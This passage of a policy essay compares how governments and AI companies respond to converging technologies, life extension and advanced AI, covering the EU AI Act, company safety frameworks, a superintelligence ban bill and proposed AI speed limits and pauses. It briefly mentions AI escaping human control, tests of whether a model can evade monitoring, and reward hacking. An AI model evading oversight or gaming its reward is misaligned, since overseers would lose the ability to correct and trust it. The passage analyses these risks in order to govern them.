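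MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if every advance is modest, people will never agree that something serious has begun. They therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. If AI did half of every researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Reaching the trigger would therefore show that AI was speeding up research considerably, but it might happen long before an explosion, or without one.

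Narayanan and Kapoor would watch how fast people adopt AI for consequential work, since their case for gradual correction depends on that speed. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, because they see a widening gap between its performance on such research and on tasks that a computer can check. Steady failure on these tests would support their view, and repeated success would count against it. The tests will be most useful if both camps say beforehand which results would change their minds.

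De Grey's mice would be an early test of life extension, and death rates would be a later one. Statistical agencies could report each year how far the decline in old people's death rates fell short of escape velocity, but the figure would change only after many people had taken an effective treatment. On de Grey's 2004 timetable, the mice would have come at least 15 years before any treatment for people.

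## What governments and AI companies have done

Governments began making policy on NBIC in 2003, when nobody had proposed a test for telling a continuation of past progress from a radical break. In their budgets and laws on converging technologies and life extension, they have nearly always acted on the view that past progress is continuing. AI policy has been more mixed since about 2023, and some of it makes sense only if a break is possible.

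### The programme Washington did not start

In 2002 Roco and Bainbridge asked the US government to make converging technologies for human performance a national research priority. Congress instead funded nanotechnology, the field they had started from. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years but created no separate programme for convergence. The Act mentions the most radical hopes of 2002 only in a list of societal concerns for officials to consider, which includes the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". In practice, this provision funded social research, such as two university centres that the NSF set up in 2005.

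The organisers tried again with *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society* (2013), which they edited with Bruce Tonn and George Whitesides after workshops on several continents. They widened convergence from four fields to nearly all of science and social life, and again called for a government-wide initiative. The NSF did adopt the word, making "growing convergence research" one of its ten big ideas in 2016 and opening a Convergence Accelerator in 2019. The Accelerator's teams have worked on ocean data, food security and tools for disabled people. By then convergence meant putting specialists from different departments on one practical problem, and the goal of raising human performance had disappeared.

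Other countries copied the form of the American programme but changed its purpose. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) records that in June 2003 a foresight report for Canada's National Research Council proposed that technologies converge on health, safe food and sound ecosystems, and added ecological science to the four fields. The report was a pilot exercise, not a funding programme. A Norwegian researcher then suggested converging technologies for salmon waters. If the same approach can be applied to both soldiers and salmon, nothing in the science itself makes human enhancement its goal.

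South Korea went further in law than any of them. Under its Industrial Convergence Promotion Act of 2011, a company whose product fits no existing standard can apply for a special certificate that allows it to sell the product. The law treats new kinds of product as a regular occurrence that can be handled through administrative procedure.

### Europe's attempt to steer

In December 2003 the European Commission asked 25 experts to study the subject, and they reported in July 2004. They defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal", so in their view someone has to choose a goal before technologies can converge. They thought that markets left alone tend to produce faster, cheaper versions of familiar things along established lines, while publicly chosen goals could lead to more disruptive inventions. On this account, whether NBIC continues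 the past or breaks with it is partly a matter of choice, which neither of the two main views allows for.

The group is best known for opposing changes to human "hardware". It proposed that research concentrate on engineering "for" the mind and body, but did not include a ban on enhancement among its 16 recommendations. Its firmest recommendation was to keep European research strictly separate from military ambitions. It also recommended a permanent observatory to monitor the research, collaboration between social scientists and engineers, and ethical review that covered social effects.

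The experts also doubted that people would want the most dramatic enhancements. They imagined a brain implant that goes on sale after successful trials. It never works for 5 per cent of buyers, and another 5 per cent lose access to it within three months. Half of the rest have to stop what they are doing and concentrate to use it, and a few users suffer brain damage. The implant fails commercially because a voice-controlled wristband that does the same job has been on sale for years. This scenario has proved more accurate than most forecasts of its time, since people now carry phones that answer spoken questions and no company sells a memory implant to healthy customers.

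Nordmann's group had some influence on what officials said but much less on what they funded. The Commission opened the public debate at a conference in Brussels in September 2004, which Coenen, Rader and Fleischer described in *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the group's concept came to be seen as the official European approach and inspired other research. But some of the Commission's own staff shaped the discussion with ideas that had little to do with the concept.

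The concern about enhancement influenced two sets of rules. In 2008 the European Commission recommended a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research. It says institutions should not pursue non-therapeutic enhancement that leads to addiction or that serves only to boost the body's performance illicitly, which leaves most enhancement unrestricted. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 is binding, and it covers some products with no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. Since 2022 the EU has put such equipment in its strictest risk class, so a company that sells a headset to sharpen healthy people's concentration must meet much the same standard as one that treats depression. Lawmakers did not have to decide where therapy ends and enhancement begins, because the regulation applies to equipment that passes current into the brain, whatever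 its purpose.

### Why medicine has no category for ageing

An American company that wants to sell a drug must show that the drug works for a stated use. Congress introduced this requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. The stated use is nearly always a disease or a recognised risk such as high blood pressure, partly because a trial needs an outcome that doctors can count. They can count heart attacks within a few years, but there is no accepted way to measure slower ageing, because ageing clocks have not yet been shown to predict a drug's effect on lifespan. Insurers also pay mostly for treating diagnosed conditions.

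Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, has wide effects, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it through ordinary medical decisions about one condition at a time. The FDA approved it for type 2 diabetes in 2017, for preventing heart attacks and strokes in diabetic patients with heart disease in 2020, and for obesity in 2021. In 2024 it extended the use against heart attacks and strokes to people with heart disease who were obese or overweight, and in 2025 it added kidney disease and a liver disease. If a future drug slowed ageing, it might also be approved one disease at a time.

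The FDA likewise regards ER-100, the first partial reprogramming treatment in a human trial, as an eye treatment. A treatment that breaks radically with past medicine could therefore be approved without any official having to consider how it would affect human lifespan. Once the FDA approves a drug for one disease, American doctors may also prescribe it for other purposes. The first healthy people to take a drug against ageing would then probably do so outside any trial, and nobody would be collecting the data needed to tell whether it worked.

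Nir Barzilai, who studies ageing at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, has been trying to change this since 2015. He and his colleagues designed a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. It would measure whether the drug delays the first of several events, including heart disease, cancer, dementia and death. FDA officials were receptive. But metformin is long out of patent, so no company would profit from a good result, and ten years later the organisers still had not raised the money.

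The FDA has accepted a longer life as a goal for dogs. In November 2023 its veterinary centre agreed that a drug from Loyal, a San Francisco company, had a reasonable expectation of lengthening the lives of large breeds. The decision is one step towards a conditional licence and does not prove that the drug works. Large dogs often die before they are ten, so a company can finish a lifespan trial in a few years. This suggests that the main obstacle to such drugs for people is the length of trials, more than any principle about what counts as a disease.

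Calling ageing a disease might not help much. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its latest list of diagnoses, but withdrew the term before the list took effect in 2022. Critics had objected that doctors would record "old age" instead of looking for a treatable cause.

Montana's legislators instead lowered the standard of evidence. Under laws passed in 2023 and 2025, licensed clinics can sell treatments that have completed only the first stage of safety testing, and patients need not be ill to buy them. Supporters of life extension campaigned for the change. It may bring treatments to customers sooner, but the sales are unlikely to show which treatments lengthen life, because people who pay for a drug and know they are getting it are poor trial subjects.

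### Permission in stages

Much AI policy also treats each new system as one more product. On 5 October 2026, for example, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

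The pilot is two months old, too young for results, but it will give the state a rough idea of how often serious mistakes occur. If doctors find none in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. This evidence is reasonable for an acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a system whose first serious mistake could not be undone.

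Liability law applies after harm has occurred. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect if the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove it. In May 2025, a US federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could sue Character.AI over her son's suicide on the theory that its chatbot was a defective product. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

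Narrow bills in Congress take a similar approach. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one that would prohibit using AI to impersonate people, which is an old offence committed with a new tool.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union put both approaches into one law. Most of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends the way the EU already regulates lifts and toys. The duties depend on what a system is for. The maker of a spam filter has almost none, while the maker of a program that ranks job applicants has to test it, document it and arrange for human oversight. This part of the law suits harms that are specific and familiar.

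A separate chapter of the law covers general-purpose models, and its duties depend on the model itself, whatever customers use it for. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The chapter suggests that legislators did not expect AI to remain an ordinary product.

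The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as planned, though the Commission gained the power to fine their developers only in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses, some of them until 2028, because the technical standards were not ready. This more familiar half of the law has taken longer, perhaps because it affects thousands of firms, while the rules on models affect only a few. It is too early to say whether either part has prevented any harm.

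### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Both companies name dangerous abilities in advance, test each new model for them, and promise stronger protections once a model has one. This approach suits a radical break from past progress, because the safeguards can take effect before anyone is hurt.

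The frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025, after testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it released the model with tighter security and filters against such requests. These measures were a burden to the company, and outsiders cannot tell how many attacks they prevented, if any.

The weakness of company safety frameworks is that a company can change its own rules. Anthropic originally promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if its rivals carried on. Anthropic's framework still includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after METR's October study of Anthropic that this threshold appeared to have been crossed already.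 No alarm had been raised, because the change was gradual and the estimate of it was uncertain.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

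The definition of what the bill would ban changed within three weeks. The first version comes from the summary that accompanied the sponsors' announcement on 3 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted the second when the sponsors unveiled the bill.

| Definition | Level of ability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeds humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
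| Summary of 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Bill of 23 September | Exceeds humans | Most domains |

The earlier wording could plausibly have covered models already on sale, and even the later one is much broader than Bostrom's. Both versions add a second test, whether a system is capable of disempowering humanity. That is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it is much harder to establish unless the system is allowed to attempt it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover current systems. By then Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would forbid a process instead of a level of intelligence, and METR has shown that investigators with enough access can at least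 estimate how far the process has gone.

The bill has little chance in the present Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety legislation. That bill went to a Senate committee.

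The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it. He and the senator both expect AI to have enormous effects, but they disagree about whether the government should restrain it. The administration's main safety measure is a process Trump created by executive order in June. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as a voluntary process in which developers may share models with the government before releasing them.

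### A speed limit and how to measure it

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. They argued that even an AI with perfectly good values could escape human control if its thinking went too far beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control.

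According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. It did include a suggested measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but researchers have been able to use perplexity since the first GPT models.

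Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Loss is now below 0.8, and striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity have appeared at that level. This means perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2. Since only about half a point separates the first ChatGPT from a model that settles famous problems, anyone setting a limit would have to choose it to the nearest hundredth or so, without knowing which abilities lay just beyond it.

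Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, and this can make it far more capable without changing its score. The Chinese technology site IT Home gave Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

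| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. Companies would also have a reason to use as much reinforcement learning as possible, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by any means. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Kaplan's objection is convincing against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against combining it with other evaluations, as OpenAI proposed.

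Legislators have so far relied on an even cruder measure, computing power. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety plans, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that threshold, many of them much less. If the count covers every stage of training, those models fall outside California's definition even though they are among the most capable in the world. Better algorithms have let developers achieve more with the same computing power, and a fixed threshold does not account for this improvement, which perplexity would at least reflect.

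Kaplan prefers a mixture of tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors based inside the company, and a tally of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants laboratories to wait before using a new model to develop the next one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to require such a wait, lasting 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. A compulsory wait would set a minimum length for every cycle of improvement, and Toby Ord has proved that such a minimum rules out growth to infinity at a finite date. Each cycle could still bring a very large improvement, so the wait would allow time to examine a model but would not make it safe.

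Amodei published this proposal a few hours before Altman and Brockman published theirs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it also includes compulsory tests by public agencies or licensed firms and a power to block dangerous models. Amodei earlier wanted disclosure first and strict rules later, but now argues that only law can make every company comply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that its example makes others race too.

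### Two pauses

Both companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to focus on safety. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees to security and safety work. These are the most expensive steps any company has taken in anticipation of a radical break.

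Their effect is hard to see. OpenAI still published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October and released new models in November, although it might have produced more without the interruption. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during its delay. The delay is six weeks, about half the time it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double at the pace METR measured in January. Amodei has said that the delay will last longer if security has not improved enough by January, but Anthropic itself will decide whether it has.

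Once its 500th patient has been treated, Utah will have a count of errors that regulators elsewhere can compare with the record of human doctors. Nobody can make such a comparison for a pause at a single laboratory, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept training through September. The best available substitute would be a record by outside auditors of what the staff found and fixed during the delay, but neither company has yet published one.
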